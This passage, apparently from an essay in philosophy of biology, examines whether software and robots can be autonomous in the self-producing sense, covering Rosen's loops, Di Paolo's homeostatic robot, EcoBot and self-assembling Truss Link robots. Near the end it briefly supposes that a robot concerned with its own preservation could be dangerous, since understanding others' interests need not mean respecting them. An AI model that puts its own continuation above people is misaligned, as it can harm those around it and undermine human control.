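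Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, uses a statistical idea from the economist Clive Granger, that one thing "causes" another if its past helps to predict the other. Seth applies this to a variable and its own past. One fits a regression that predicts the variable from the environment's past alone, then a second regression that also includes the variable's own past, and compares the variances of the errors:

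G-autonomy = ln(error variance without its own past ÷ error variance with it)

If predictions of an animal's speed have an error variance of 4 when they use only its surroundings, and 1 when they also use its earlier speeds, the score is ln(4/1), or about 1.39. If including its earlier speeds doesn't improve the predictions, the score is 0. In Seth's simulation of predators and prey, evolutionary adaptation raised the score.

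The two measures are closely related. Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that the regression approach and an information-theoretic one are equivalent for variables that follow a bell curve. By the same mathematics, the animal's 1.39 corresponds to exactly 1 bit for A.

So the animal scores the same as the box that only stores its number. A high score shows that a system's future depends on its own state and not only on its surroundings, which rules out systems driven entirely by their environment. It does not show that the system produces itself, that it would fall apart if it stopped doing so, or that any of its states are better for it than others. A summary of the 2008 work by the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences reports a close relationship between this measure of autonomy and memory. A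 memory chip that holds its contents perfectly would score higher than almost any other system of its size.

The measures don't locate the system's boundary either. In an earlier version of *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) show that A and A* never fall when the boundary widens to include more of the surroundings, and they suggest widening it until the score stops rising. But this procedure would join unrelated things. For example, two boxes on different desks, each keeping its own number, score 1 bit each and 2 bits together.

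Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, adds that scores based on observed behaviour depend on the task and the surroundings, so they are not intrinsic to the agent. She instead proposes setting a system into each of its possible states and observing what it does next, which reveals its mechanism. The results don't depend on a particular task, but an undisturbed memory chip would still score very highly.

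*Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) proposes measuring autopoiesis by how much of its own information a system produces. The paper rejects measures of shared information for this purpose because two things can occur together without either causing the other. Its measure is zero if the environment produces all of the system's information. But a system can produce information without producing enzymes, as a random-number generator does. A measure closer to the autopoietic tradition would have to record what happens to each part when the others stop working.

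### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle begins with a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket. The blanket is a set of states that separates a system's inside from its outside, in the sense that once we know the state of the blanket, knowing the inside tells us nothing more about the outside, and vice versa. A cell's blanket might consist of the receptors through which the world affects it and the machinery through which it affects the world. Friston argues that if something with such a boundary persists, we can describe its inside as encoding estimates of what is outside, and its actions as keeping its sensory states close to what those estimates predict. "Free energy" is roughly a measure of the mismatch between the sensory states and the predictions.

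Friston proposed the free energy principle as a general theory of life, and others claimed that it captures the central insight of autopoiesis. One objection is that Markov blankets are too common. For example, two pendulum clocks on the same wooden beam influence each other only through the beam, so in a simple model the beam is a blanket between them. Guénin-Carlut (2026) recounts in *A Tale of Two Principles* that some proponents embraced this breadth and presented the principle as a theory of every "thing". It may be a good theory of things, but if it applies to all of them, we can't use it to identify which are autonomous.

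Albantakis reads the condition more strictly. She evolved small artificial networks whose sensors and motors separate the rest of the network from its environment, but she denies that they have a blanket in Friston's sense, because they do not organize themselves. If she is right, the requirement of self-organization excludes these networks even though they have a statistical boundary.

Kathryn Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) makes a deeper criticism. According to Guénin-Carlut, Nave argues that the principle fails to account for the thermodynamic processes that build an organism's regularities in the first place. Ward (2026), in *Modeling non-dual awareness via constraint closure*, describes Nave's positive view, which is that an organism's constraints are inherently unstable and its own activity has to keep repairing or replacing them. A stone also stays within a narrow range of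 states, but it needs no activity to do so. If we start with a boundary and a fixed set of possible states, and describe how a system stays among them, we miss the difference between a stone and a cell that matters most to this tradition. Di Paolo and other enactivists had objected on similar grounds that the principle neglects history and the way living things constitute themselves.

Guénin-Carlut concedes a good deal in his reply. A pendulum obeys a simple law of motion only until friction wears through its string. Similarly, he suggests, Friston's original principle describes what an organism does while its constraints hold. A newer "relational" version, due to Chris Fields and others, would describe how the organism remakes those constraints. Together, the two versions would give a mathematical basis for Moreno and Mossio's account of organisms.

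This answers the objection that the mathematics can have nothing to do with self-production. The Markov blanket still fails as a criterion, because in the combined theory the cell differs from the stone by remaking constraints. Enactivists who made that difference their criterion can take the reply as agreement on the main point.

### One continuum for machines and organisms

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University who helped to make xenobots (small moving bodies built from frog cells), places machines and organisms on a single scale, an "axis of persuadability", according to how one can change what they do. One has to alter a mechanical clock's parts, but one can reset a thermostat, train a dog, and give a person reasons. Levin rejects the search for a line that divides these systems in kind. He points out that every human being began as a single cell, and that nobody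 has found a moment in development when mere chemistry gave way to a mind.

Other gradualists use several scales. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes one account that characterizes agency by goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality together, and another that gives each AI system a profile of separate scores. Fourie contrasts such views with enactivism, which requires an agent to meet all three of its conditions (individuality, asymmetry and normativity).

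Levin's scale helps people decide how to deal with an unfamiliar system, and experiments can show where a system belongs on it. But a system's place on the scale depends on what works for the person trying to influence it. A chatbot responds to arguments and a bacterium does not, so the chatbot seems to belong much closer to people. The enactivist can accept that ranking and still say that the bacterium has something to lose and the chatbot does not, because the scale doesn't measure what each system's existence depends on. If Levin replied that only persuadability makes a difference in the laboratory, he would probably be wrong, since researchers can stop a cell from making its membrane and watch what happens.

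The argument from embryos is weaker against organizational autonomy than against theories of mind, since a fertilized egg already maintains itself. The origin of life supports Levin better, because it involved a gradual change from chemistry that nobody would call autonomous to cells that everyone in the tradition calls autonomous. Even so, the protocell in the pond shows that a system can pass, through small steps, a point where its survival starts to depend on what it does.

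## Can software be autonomous in this sense?

The protocell in the pond came to depend on its own activity after a small change in its surroundings. Nothing in that example obviously requires chemistry, so one can ask whether a computer program could do the same. Writers in the autopoietic tradition mostly doubt it, but some of their reasons exclude only the programs people write today, while others would exclude every possible program.

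### Simulated storms and virtual creatures

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. He was arguing that running the right program is not enough to have a mind, but the point applies equally to self-production, because simulating a process is not the same as carrying it out.

A running program is nevertheless a physical process that uses electricity and changes the charge in millions of tiny circuits. A defender of autonomous software can therefore agree that a simulated bacterium is not a bacterium and still claim that the process inside the computer could consist of parts that maintain one another. Searle's remark does not refute this claim, but it means that nobody can establish it by describing the simulated world. In the grid model of 1974, a link in the ring "decays" when the computer replaces one stored number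 with another. This leaves the memory in as good a condition as before, so nothing in the computer has decayed or needs repair.

Margaret Boden made a related argument in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), which separated three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest, to metabolize is just to use energy, and even a virtual creature (one that exists only in a computer's memory) does that, because the computer needs power. In the second, a creature has its own supply of energy and uses it for its own activity, as a robot with a battery might. Many artificial-life programs give each creature an "energy" score that rises when it eats, but the score is not energy, and the computer uses about as much electricity for a creature with a score of 5 as for one with a score of 500. In the third and strictest sense, a body budgets its energy to build and maintain itself through many interlocking chemical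 processes. Boden thought life requires metabolism in this sense, which virtual creatures lack.

The strict sense of autonomy requires that the energy a system uses go into rebuilding the thing that uses it. A critic could say that the word "chemical" in the definition rules out software in advance, but this requirement does not mention chemistry, so it is much harder to dismiss as a bias towards carbon-based life.

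### Rosen's loop

Robert Rosen went further than Boden in thinking that no computer could even simulate what is distinctive about organisms. He developed his theory from 1958 and set it out most fully in *Life Itself* (1991).

Rosen revived two of Aristotle's kinds of cause. The material cause of a table is the wood, and its efficient cause is the carpenter. In a cell, food is the material cause and enzymes provide much of the efficient cause. But enzymes wear out, so something must make new ones, something else must renew whatever does that, and so on, seemingly without end. Rosen closed this series into a loop of three steps, which he called a metabolism-repair system, or (M,R)-system.

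| Step | What goes in | What does the making | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | A, food from the environment | f, roughly the cell's enzymes | B, the cell's network of products |
| Repair | B | Φ | f |
| Replication | f | B | Φ |

In symbols, B = f(A), f = Φ(B) and Φ = B(f). Everything that does some making also comes out of one of the steps, and only the food arrives from outside. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation, and he held that a material system is an organism if and only if it has it. ("Replication" here means renewing the repair function, not producing offspring.)

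According to *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010), the claim that an organism must generate its own catalysts is not controversial, but Rosen's corollary that an organism therefore has no simulable model is. Rosen reasoned about a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Each appearance of a component in the machine has to be a separate physical state. To produce f, the machine needs an earlier Φ, which needs an earlier B, which needs an earlier f, and so on without a beginning. Rosen counted a process as simulable only if a machine could finish calculating it in a finite number of steps, and this calculation never finishes.

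Juan Carlos Letelier and his co-workers argued that autopoietic systems are a subset of (M,R)-systems. If they and Rosen were both right, the ring on the 1974 grid, one of the first models of autopoiesis, did not simulate it.

### Three programs that write one another

In *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009), Mossio, Longo and Stewart answered Rosen by solving his equations in the lambda calculus. This is a formal language from the 1930s in which a program can take other programs as input and return programs as output. It can express anything a Turing machine can compute.

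In this notation, (xy) means the result of running program x on input y. Substituting Rosen's equations into one another leaves a single condition on f:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

If G is the operation on the right, the condition becomes f = G(f). So f must be a fixed point of G, meaning that G leaves it unchanged, just as halving 6 and adding 3 gives 6. In the lambda calculus, an operator called Y produces a fixed point for any operation. So f = YG satisfies the condition, and B and Φ follow from it. Mossio and colleagues describe the result as a program that writes a second program, which writes a third, which writes the first.

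They offer this only as proof that a solution exists, and admit that we can learn nothing about metabolism from it. They also think biologists should loosen Rosen's third equation, because if Φ corresponds to nucleic acids, a cell needs enzymes to make Φ but does not make it *out of* enzymes.

Rubin and colleagues reply that the solution depends on a definition of computability that lets a calculation run forever. If every calculation has to finish, they say, checking that the loop closes runs into the halting problem, Turing's result that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. They also object that the equations do not accurately represent Rosen's scheme.

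The first objection has some force against the solution that Mossio and colleagues give. By the condition above, a computer has to start running f in order to run f, so it never delivers B. But there is a much simpler solution, in which three programs each ignore their input and write the next, with the third writing the first. Programmers sometimes write such relays as a puzzle. This relay satisfies all three equations, and every step finishes immediately. The halting problem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it does not prevent us from understanding these three. The relay as a whole never ends, but neither does an operating system, and a simulation of something alive has no final answer to reach.

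The relay counts against Rosen's corollary, but it also shows how easy his equations are to satisfy, since it takes in food and does nothing with it. The equations do not capture what separates a bacterium from three programs that print one another.

Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey tried to defend the corollary on different grounds. They argued that Rosen's loop is impredicative, meaning that it defines something by reference to a collection that already includes it, and that nothing impredicative is computable. Mossio and colleagues deny both claims, and point to a system of logic that is impredicative yet underlies some programming languages. By 2008 Chemero and Turvey had accepted that impredicative definitions can be computable.

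Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, gives enactivists another reason not to rely on Rosen here. Rosen's argument assumes that one can model a living system without reference to time or to what it is made from, and enactivists reject both assumptions. Some later versions of Rosen's model do include time. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), for example, add it to a variant by Jannie Hofmeyr that is still closed to efficient causation. Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández and colleagues report in *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* that they implemented a simple (M,R)-system on a computer.

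None of this affects Rosen's other argument, which depends on his distinction between a simulation and a model. A model, in his sense, must have the same pattern of efficient causes as the thing it models. A Turing machine has only one efficient cause, the head that reads and writes the tape, and running the machine does not produce the head. The programs in the relay do not strictly make one another either, because a single processor makes them all by operating on each program as material. Mossio and colleagues accept this, and say that in this sense life is "definitely not computable".

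This argument is a more exact version of Searle's point that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. It is not really about computability, since a watch does not make its own wheels either, and the limits of algorithms are not the reason.

### Do organisms exceed algorithms?

Rubin and colleagues use "non-computable" in an unusual way. They do not mean that nobody can simulate an organism. They mean that a step-by-step rule for manipulating symbols cannot fully characterize how a living system produces the conditions of its own existence. They also separate three claims that people often run together:

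- No algorithm can generate the system's behaviour.
- No finite set of axioms can completely describe the system.
- Explanations that treat the system as an information processor leave out something important, such as meaning or autonomy, even when their predictions succeed.

They attribute the first two claims to Rosen and the third to Maturana, Varela and the enactivists. The distinction helps because the third claim can be true when the first is false. A program might predict every movement of a bacterium without explaining why some of those movements are good for it.

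Their protein-folding example is less helpful. Following Rosen, they hold that no algorithm can capture how a protein folds into its working shape, and they note that AlphaFold, a program that predicts these shapes, depends on a database of experimentally determined structures and still makes errors. But errors in one program do not show that no program could do better.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, draw a similar distinction between being computable and computing. Their example is James Watt's steam engine governor. Engineers can describe its behaviour mathematically and could program a computer to imitate it, but most people would say that this behaviour follows from the governor's physical design and that the governor calculates nothing. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands suspect that cognitive science has mistaken a limit on formal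 description for a limit on minds, and want researchers to take non-algorithmic possibilities seriously.

They also note that every proof of undecidability in a physical system relies on an infinity somewhere, such as an endless tape or perfect precision, which weakens the case for such possibilities. Mathematicians have proved undecidability in models of nature, not in nature itself. The same applies to the halting objection, because a real computer has finite memory. If it runs without outside input, it must eventually stop or return exactly to an earlier state, and in principle one could wait and see which.

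Their most radical claim is that even a laptop is not computational in itself, because "computation" is a mathematical description that we apply to physical things. If so, an argument that a machine cannot be autonomous has to be based on what the machine physically does, not on the claim that it is only computing.

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that organisms and algorithms differ in the problems they deal with. A paramecium has to drill through water as if through syrup, whereas a porpoise hardly notices the water's viscosity but has to deal with its flow. What is relevant about water therefore depends on the organism. Any situation has endlessly many features, and an organism has to pick out the few that matter before any rule can apply. An algorithm operates in what Jaeger and colleagues call a "small world", where someone has already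 fixed the symbols and the rules. They conclude that the agency of organisms is not computational at its core.

The phrase "small world" may suggest more than the argument supports. A computer's basic operations are fixed in advance, but so are the letters of the alphabet, and that does not limit what people can write about. Jaeger and colleagues say that the rules may settle a problem only implicitly, but in that loose sense a bacterium's inherited chemistry also settles in advance which molecules it can respond to. They also argue that an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it continually reshape one another, which may well mean that nobody could list all the possibilities beforehand. That would limit what a formal description can cover, but it leaves open whether a particular machine could maintain itself.

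They rely more on another claim, that things are relevant only to a being with its own goals and that real motivation can arise only from precariousness. This is the tradition's argument from stakes. Because it is not about algorithms, it would apply to a steam engine as much as to a computer, and it would not apply to a computer that was precarious in the right way.

### Wear, work and the power supply

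Ordinary programs do not seem precarious. The text of a program does not wear out. Running it takes energy, but the wall socket supplies that energy whether the program is doing something useful or adding the same two numbers forever. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, observe that designers deliberately make the power supply independent of whether a machine's calculations are right or wrong.

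The physical state of a running program is more fragile than this suggests. Most computers hold running programs in memory chips that leak charge and would soon lose their contents if a circuit did not rewrite them many times a second. So work inside the computer counteracts decay, but the program does not do that work. The circuit refreshes the memory in the same way whatever is stored there, and it maintains the program as the nurse looked after her unconscious patient.

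A programmer could change this arrangement. Suppose a program keeps a copy of itself on each of three disks, and each disk has a 10 per cent chance of failing in any month (the numbers are invented). At the end of each month a technician replaces any failed disk with a blank one. If the program does nothing, it has about a 78 per cent chance of losing all three copies within two years. If it copies itself onto the blank disks every month, it is lost only if all three disks fail in the same month, which has about a 2.4 per cent chance of happening over two years.

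This program's continued existence depends largely on what it does. The decay is real, since no programmer wrote a rule that makes disks fail, and the repair is real too. Software can therefore maintain itself in some respects, but this program maintains only its own text. The technician supplies the disks, and other people make the processor that does the copying, so the program is much more like a virus than a bacterium.

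A program depends on a processor that can already do the work the program needs done. A bacterium also depends on its surroundings for sugar, but sugar is raw material that the bacterium's own enzymes have to break down and rebuild.

### A Turing machine that fits the definition

Villalobos and Dewhurst argue that enactivists' own definition of autonomy does not exclude computers. They begin with a thermostat whose sensor is in one house and whose radiator is in another. The sensor affects the radiator but not the other way round, so the system has an entry and an exit. When both parts are in the same house, the radiator warms the air, the air affects the sensor, and the circuit closes. Enactivists describe an animal's loop of sensing and moving in the same way.

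A physically built Turing machine has the same circular form if we regard the tape as its environment. What the head writes and where it moves determine what it reads next. A machine that read one tape and wrote on another would lack this closure.

Enactivists also say that an autonomous system determines its own responses. Villalobos and Dewhurst answer that a Turing machine does so too, like Maturana's tape recorder. Given the same 0, one machine may replace it with a 1 and move one way along the tape, while another leaves it alone and moves the other way. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) cites as further support the closed paths that simple machines follow through their possible states. But a set of traffic lights also follows a closed path, from green to amber to red and back to green.

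This argument succeeds against some enactivist descriptions of the nervous system, much as Villalobos and Ward's earlier criticism did. It does not show that a Turing machine is organizationally closed in Varela's sense, which requires processes to depend on one another for their *generation*. The marks on the tape affect what the head does next, but they do not produce or maintain the head.

Enactivists have also added precariousness to their definition. Their reason did not depend on Villalobos and Dewhurst's example, because they had already recognised that patterns in an abstract model, such as the glider, can satisfy a purely formal definition of closure. The requirement does not mention computers, though it may look like a way of keeping them out. A standard Turing machine does fail it, because the head is undamaged when someone takes away the tape and will work again when the tape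 comes back.

The requirement would beg the question if no computer could ever meet it, but Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine one that might, a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical fuel and uses its calculations to find more. The calculations and the fuel supply would each stop without the other. Villalobos and Dewhurst claim only that this comes close to precariousness, and they leave aside whether the machine would have norms or purposes.

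Their caution seems right, because a machine that ran out of fuel would be in the same position as a laptop with a flat battery. They add that making the machine's materials fragile, however fragile, would not be enough either. A Turing machine carved out of ice would soon melt, but its calculations would do nothing to keep it frozen. Requiring precariousness therefore excludes existing computers without begging the question, but it does not exclude computers as such.

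### What programs and machines would need together

An answer to Searle and Boden would require self-maintenance in the hardware, not only in a simulated world. The program on three disks goes a small way towards this, because its copying prevents a real loss.

Rosen's surviving argument implies a much stricter requirement. The system would have to produce whatever produces it, so the program would need to control the production of the processors and memory that run it. It could get some of what it needs from outside, as humans get some of their vitamins from food, but not finished processors. The result would be something like Maturana and Varela's factory that builds its own robots and walls, with the program running the factory and the factory renewing the computers.

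This production would also have to be necessary for the system's continued existence. If its processors lasted ten years without maintenance, the system could do nothing for ten years and still exist. That might not disqualify it, since bacterial spores can also stay dormant for a long time, but for most of that period any threat to its existence would be distant. The system's energy supply would have to depend on how well it ran, and it would have to detect when its energy or stock of working parts was falling and adjust its behaviour in time. Programs already do this kind of detection and adjustment well. Software in large data centres routinely detects failing machines and moves their work to others, although people build and replace the machines.

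Jaeger and colleagues' requirement that a system have goals of its own would then be easier to meet. A system could have such goals even though designers started it, just as a bacterium can even though natural selection shaped it. This depends on whether some things would still be good or bad for the system if its designers lost interest in it. A system that had to keep renewing itself would have as good a claim to this as a bacterium does.

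Theorists who accept sensorimotor autonomy require less. On their view, a body built by others may be enough if it has a self-regulating network of habits. On the stricter view, the program by itself would never be the autonomous system. It would be part of a system that also included the computers, the factory and the power supply, much as a genome is part of a cell.

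## Robots that maintain themselves

Unlike a program, a robot has a body that wears out and a battery that runs down. But people build that body and usually repair it. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, explain why this matters so much to theorists of autonomy. They argue that in the simplest organisms, building oneself and acting on one's surroundings are two aspects of a single organization, which we can separate only in thought. For example, a bacterium builds its own flagella, and the same metabolism supplies both the materials and the power to turn them.

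As some organisms grew larger and came to depend on moving about, they evolved a specialized system for sensing and moving that is decoupled from metabolism, although metabolism still builds and maintains it. Most robots have a counterpart to this system but lack anything like the metabolism that supports it. Moreno and Etxeberria ask whether people could build an organization like that of living things, and whether this kind of agency could rest on different principles.

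### Two design principles

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, translated the enactivist theory of agency into two principles for people who build artificial systems.

1. The system must be able to generate its own identity, at some level of description.
2. The system must be able to regulate its sensing and moving actively, in relation to a limit of viability.

A robot is still the same robot when it is switched off, whereas an organism stops existing when its activity stops, so the robot fails the first principle. Froese and Ziemke call meeting this principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI, because the principle seems to rule out the two usual ways of making autonomous robots. An engineer who designs a robot directly also decides what the robot is. In artificial evolution, a computer tests many variants of a robot and breeds from the best, but a designer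 still has to specify roughly what the variants are. Froese and Ziemke want engineers to design conditions in which an agent would form itself.

The second principle is easier to meet, but Froese and Ziemke argue that without the first it does not give a system goals of its own. They discuss a hypothetical robot, due to Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, that moves around a table without stopping or falling off. If the experimenter adds a rule that the robot must stay on one half, crossing the middle counts as failure but makes no difference to the robot. The argument is convincing for the middle of the table but less so for the edge, because a fall may break the robot whatever the experimenter decides.

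Froese and Ziemke's best example of a moving system for the first principle is a simulation by Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki, who extended the 1974 grid model with rules that let links join the membrane, leave it, or shift position without breaking it. The simulated cell moved towards regions with more substrate because its membrane broke and closed again more often on the side facing away from them. Its movement came from the same process that kept it whole, much as Moreno and Etxeberria describe in the simplest organisms. But the cell did not regulate this movement, and Froese and Ziemke concluded that nobody had yet made an artificial system that satisfied both principles.

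People who work with robots have mostly started from the second principle. None of the robots discussed below makes its own components. They differ in whether they would run down without their own activity, and in who set the range they try to stay within.

### A robot with its sensors swapped

People who wear goggles that distort their vision are clumsy at first but eventually adapt. Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) describes a simulated robot that adapts in a similar way. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to find controllers that steered the robot to one light after another and kept the activity of each simulated neuron within a certain range. When a neuron's activity left its range, a rule began to change the neuron's connections, and the changes stopped when the activity returned.

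Di Paolo then swapped the robot's left and right light sensors, so that it turned away from lights. In most cases this also pushed neurons out of their range, which set off changes in their connections. After a long time moving away from the lights, robots adapted and approached them again. They also recovered when he drastically altered the strength of their sensors or motors. Di Paolo took the principle from Ross Ashby, who proposed in the early days of cybernetics that a system could adapt by reorganizing itself whenever a vital quantity left its limits and stopping when it found an arrangement that kept the quantity within them.

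The rule for changing connections does not refer to light. The robot recovers because evolution happened to produce controllers whose neurons are stable when the robot is approaching lights. Froese and Ziemke point out that this link is largely arbitrary, since a controller could also evolve whose neurons are stable while the robot goes the wrong way. The swap did not push the neurons out of their stable range in every case, and when they stay within it, the connections do not change, however badly the robot steers.

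Too much activity does not damage a simulated neuron, so the robot would not run down if it left its neurons out of range. Di Paolo's range therefore determines when the controller changes, but the robot's existence does not depend on it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a system can correct its behaviour by monitoring only itself. That is a large part of adaptivity, and the experiment shows that the mechanism for it can be simple. *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (Di Paolo, 2010) revisits the model and also considers whether habits could be a higher form of autonomous identity.

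### Robots that look after their energy

Chris Melhuish and colleagues built EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbial fuel cells. Microbes inside the cells break down unrefined biological material, and the cells turn some of the energy released into electricity. A later model, EcoBot-III, added an artificial digestive system. Melhuish and colleagues say that a robot has energetic autonomy if it recharges only by interacting with its environment and does work that requires more energy than it had at the start.

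A robot that ran on microbial fuel cells and found all its own food would have to keep foraging to keep moving. But as Froese and Ziemke note, a robot that runs out of power rests until someone recharges it. The microbes in the fuel cells, however, could die, and unlike the robot, they make their own components. Melhuish and colleagues accordingly describe the machine as a symbiosis between microbes and a robot, and do not claim that the robot has a metabolism.

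Froese and Ziemke suggest looking at the foraging and the energy supply instead of the robot. These processes depend on each other, because the foraging feeds the microbes that power it. They would form a precarious network that could count as autonomous even though the robot's body does not. This is close to Varela's treatment of the algae and fungi in a lichen, but the partnership is less equal because the robot's casing and motors would survive the death of the microbes. Froese and Ziemke admit that nobody yet knows how to identify an autonomous system made up of such processes.

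Another approach leaves the hardware alone and changes what the robot learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and comes to prefer those that earn more of a numerical reward, which a programmer defines. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward depends on how well the agent keeps certain internal variables, such as its energy level, within a preferred range. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives a general form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

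r = r_task − λ Σ ρᵢ Φ(vᵢ)

Here r_task is the reward for doing the job, vᵢ is an internal variable, Φ measures how far it is outside its range, ρᵢ is its importance, and λ sets the weight of internal regulation relative to the job.

Candia-Rivera says that this may ensure that success at the job cannot compensate for severe internal instability, but that depends on the values chosen. Suppose the preferred range for a battery is 40 to 80 per cent, the penalty is 1 for each point outside it, and both ρ and λ are 0.5. With the battery at 20 per cent, the agent loses 5. If the job earns 8, the agent still gains overall by ignoring its battery. The designer could prevent this with a penalty that rises steeply as the battery nears zero, but would have to choose that penalty too. The designer also decides how a low battery affects the agent's general behaviour. Candia-Rivera describes one scheme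 in which the agent becomes more cautious and another in which it explores more. He grants that the objectives of current embodied AI are "externally imposed by design".

If the designer of a real robot set its preferred battery charge at 0 to 5 per cent, though, the robot would try to keep its battery almost flat and would soon stop. That range would be bad by a standard the designer did not invent, but the standard concerns only whether the robot can operate, not whether it exists.

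### Robots that take in parts

In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) focus on the robot's body. They set two conditions for calling a process "robot metabolism". The robot must grow using only its own abilities, with help only from robots made of the same components. It may take in only energy and material, and the material must be robots or robot parts.

The robots are built from motorized bars called Truss Links, which weigh 280 grams each and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. Magnets at the ends let a link attach to others at many angles. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined to make a flat shape and then folded up into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it over 66.5 per cent faster down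 a 10-degree slope.

In another test, a tetrahedron replaced its walking stick. It first attached itself to a spare link. The old link then contracted, let go and fell off, following the routine links use when their batteries run low. The tetrahedron toppled over twice to get into position, lifted the new link and walked away.

A person operated the robots from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. The flat shape could fold into a tetrahedron only by crawling off a ledge and leaning against an obstacle that the researchers had put there. They adjusted this set-up over 37 attempts, and the first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. To estimate what would happen without an operator, they ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each with random movements. The flat shape formed in 44.3 per cent of them and the tetrahedron in none. Wyder and colleagues conclude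 that more runs would eventually produce a tetrahedron, since the physical robot did. Even so, random movement is a poor substitute for an operator who knew which shape the robot was supposed to form.

Wyder and colleagues compare their links to the amino acids from which organisms build proteins. Organisms do take in some amino acids ready-made, but an amino acid does little until a cell builds it into a protein, whereas a Truss Link already has motors and a battery and can crawl by itself. Adding a link is more like gaining an extra leg than digesting food. A self-producing system can still take in finished parts, as some sea slugs do when they keep working chloroplasts from the algae they eat. But the slug makes the rest of its body, while no part of the tetrahedron makes any other part.

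A tetrahedron could in principle replace all its links one at a time and keep its shape, which would pass Jonas's test of keeping its form while its matter changes. If links also failed often, the tetrahedron would last only as long as it kept replacing them. It would then be truly precarious without having to manufacture motors. In the experiments, the robot replaced only one link, and its operator decided when. A tetrahedron that sat still would also have kept its shape, at least until its links ran low on power and let go.

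### Vulnerability by design

In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that regulate their internal states as organisms do, using soft robotics for their bodies. A soft robot is made of flexible materials that can tear, so contact with the world can harm it. Man and Damasio suggested that such a machine might have something like feelings, which would motivate it, let it evaluate its own behaviour, and perhaps help it adapt to changing conditions.

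Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested part of the idea in software. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits. Taking in a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the network's learning rate (how much it changes after each example), and taking in one from 5 to 9 raised it. After classifying a digit, the network chose whether to accept or reject it by comparing how well it would classify a store of recent examples after each choice.

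The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits chosen at random, so that, for example, images labelled "zero" became "nine" and had the opposite effect on the learning rate. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or one for every 100 digits, the ordinary network fell almost to chance while the vulnerable one kept improving. Man and colleagues did not compare the vulnerable network with standard methods that also adjust learning rates automatically, so their results do not show that vulnerability is the best way to get this benefit.

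The researchers criticize earlier work, including Di Paolo's robot, for building homeostasis "from the outside-in", by programming a system to keep some arbitrary value within a range. In their network, a bad decision impairs the machinery that makes the next decision. This is a real improvement, since an overactive neuron in Di Paolo's robot does no such harm. But the network selects the version of itself that classifies better, and accurate classification is the researchers' goal. The network would also still exist if its learning rate fell to zero, because its stored connections would stay the same.

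A soft body is easily damaged, but fragility alone gives it nothing at stake, just as it gives a Turing machine carved out of ice nothing at stake. A soft robot that could tear, and could seal its tears with material it had collected, would have more at stake than one that could only tear. Man and colleagues also recognise that a robot concerned with its own preservation might be dangerous. In 2019 they proposed giving such robots further feelings so that the robots could understand the self-interest of others. This would not remove the danger, because a robot could understand others' interests without respecting them.

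### Can a designed need belong to the robot?

Many critics would reject all of these proposals on the grounds that when an engineer gives a robot a need, the standard for meeting it is still the engineer's. Soto, who emphasizes that organisms are products of a long history of reproduction, concludes that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own. On this view, any agency a machine seems to show reflects the agency of the people who made it.

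But organisms do not choose their needs either. A bacterium needs sugar because of the metabolism it inherited, and no one thinks the need therefore belongs to its ancestors. The critic can answer that an engineer has purposes and natural selection does not, so there is nobody else to own the bacterium's need. The difference is real, but two parties can have an interest in the same thing. Farmers have bred cattle to eat a lot because they want the meat, but the hunger still belongs to the cattle.

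Biologists also design needs, and a designed need can still be the organism's own. They often disable a gene that a bacterium uses to make an amino acid, so that the bacterium can grow only where they supply that amino acid. They do this for their own convenience, for example to stop the strain from spreading outside the laboratory. But a cell that runs out of the amino acid can no longer replace its proteins, and it will eventually die even if the biologists have forgotten about it.

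Soto could correctly reply that the biologists only modified an organism that already had a history. The example therefore does not show that something wholly designed could have needs. But defenders of the organizational approach cannot rely on this reply, because under their approach even a bacterium that chemists had assembled from scratch would have norms. For the same reason, Froese and Ziemke's demand that a designer have no direct influence on an agent seems too strong. It concerns how a system began rather than what keeps it in existence, which is the subject of their first principle.

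A better test is whether someone could remove the need without changing what the system depends on. Di Paolo could have widened the range for his neurons, and the robot would no longer have "needed" to keep them in the old one, though it would still have depended on all the same things. A biologist can free the bacterium from its need for the amino acid only by restoring its ability to make it. The need for battery power falls between these cases, because no change to the software can remove it, but a robot that runs out of power only stops working.

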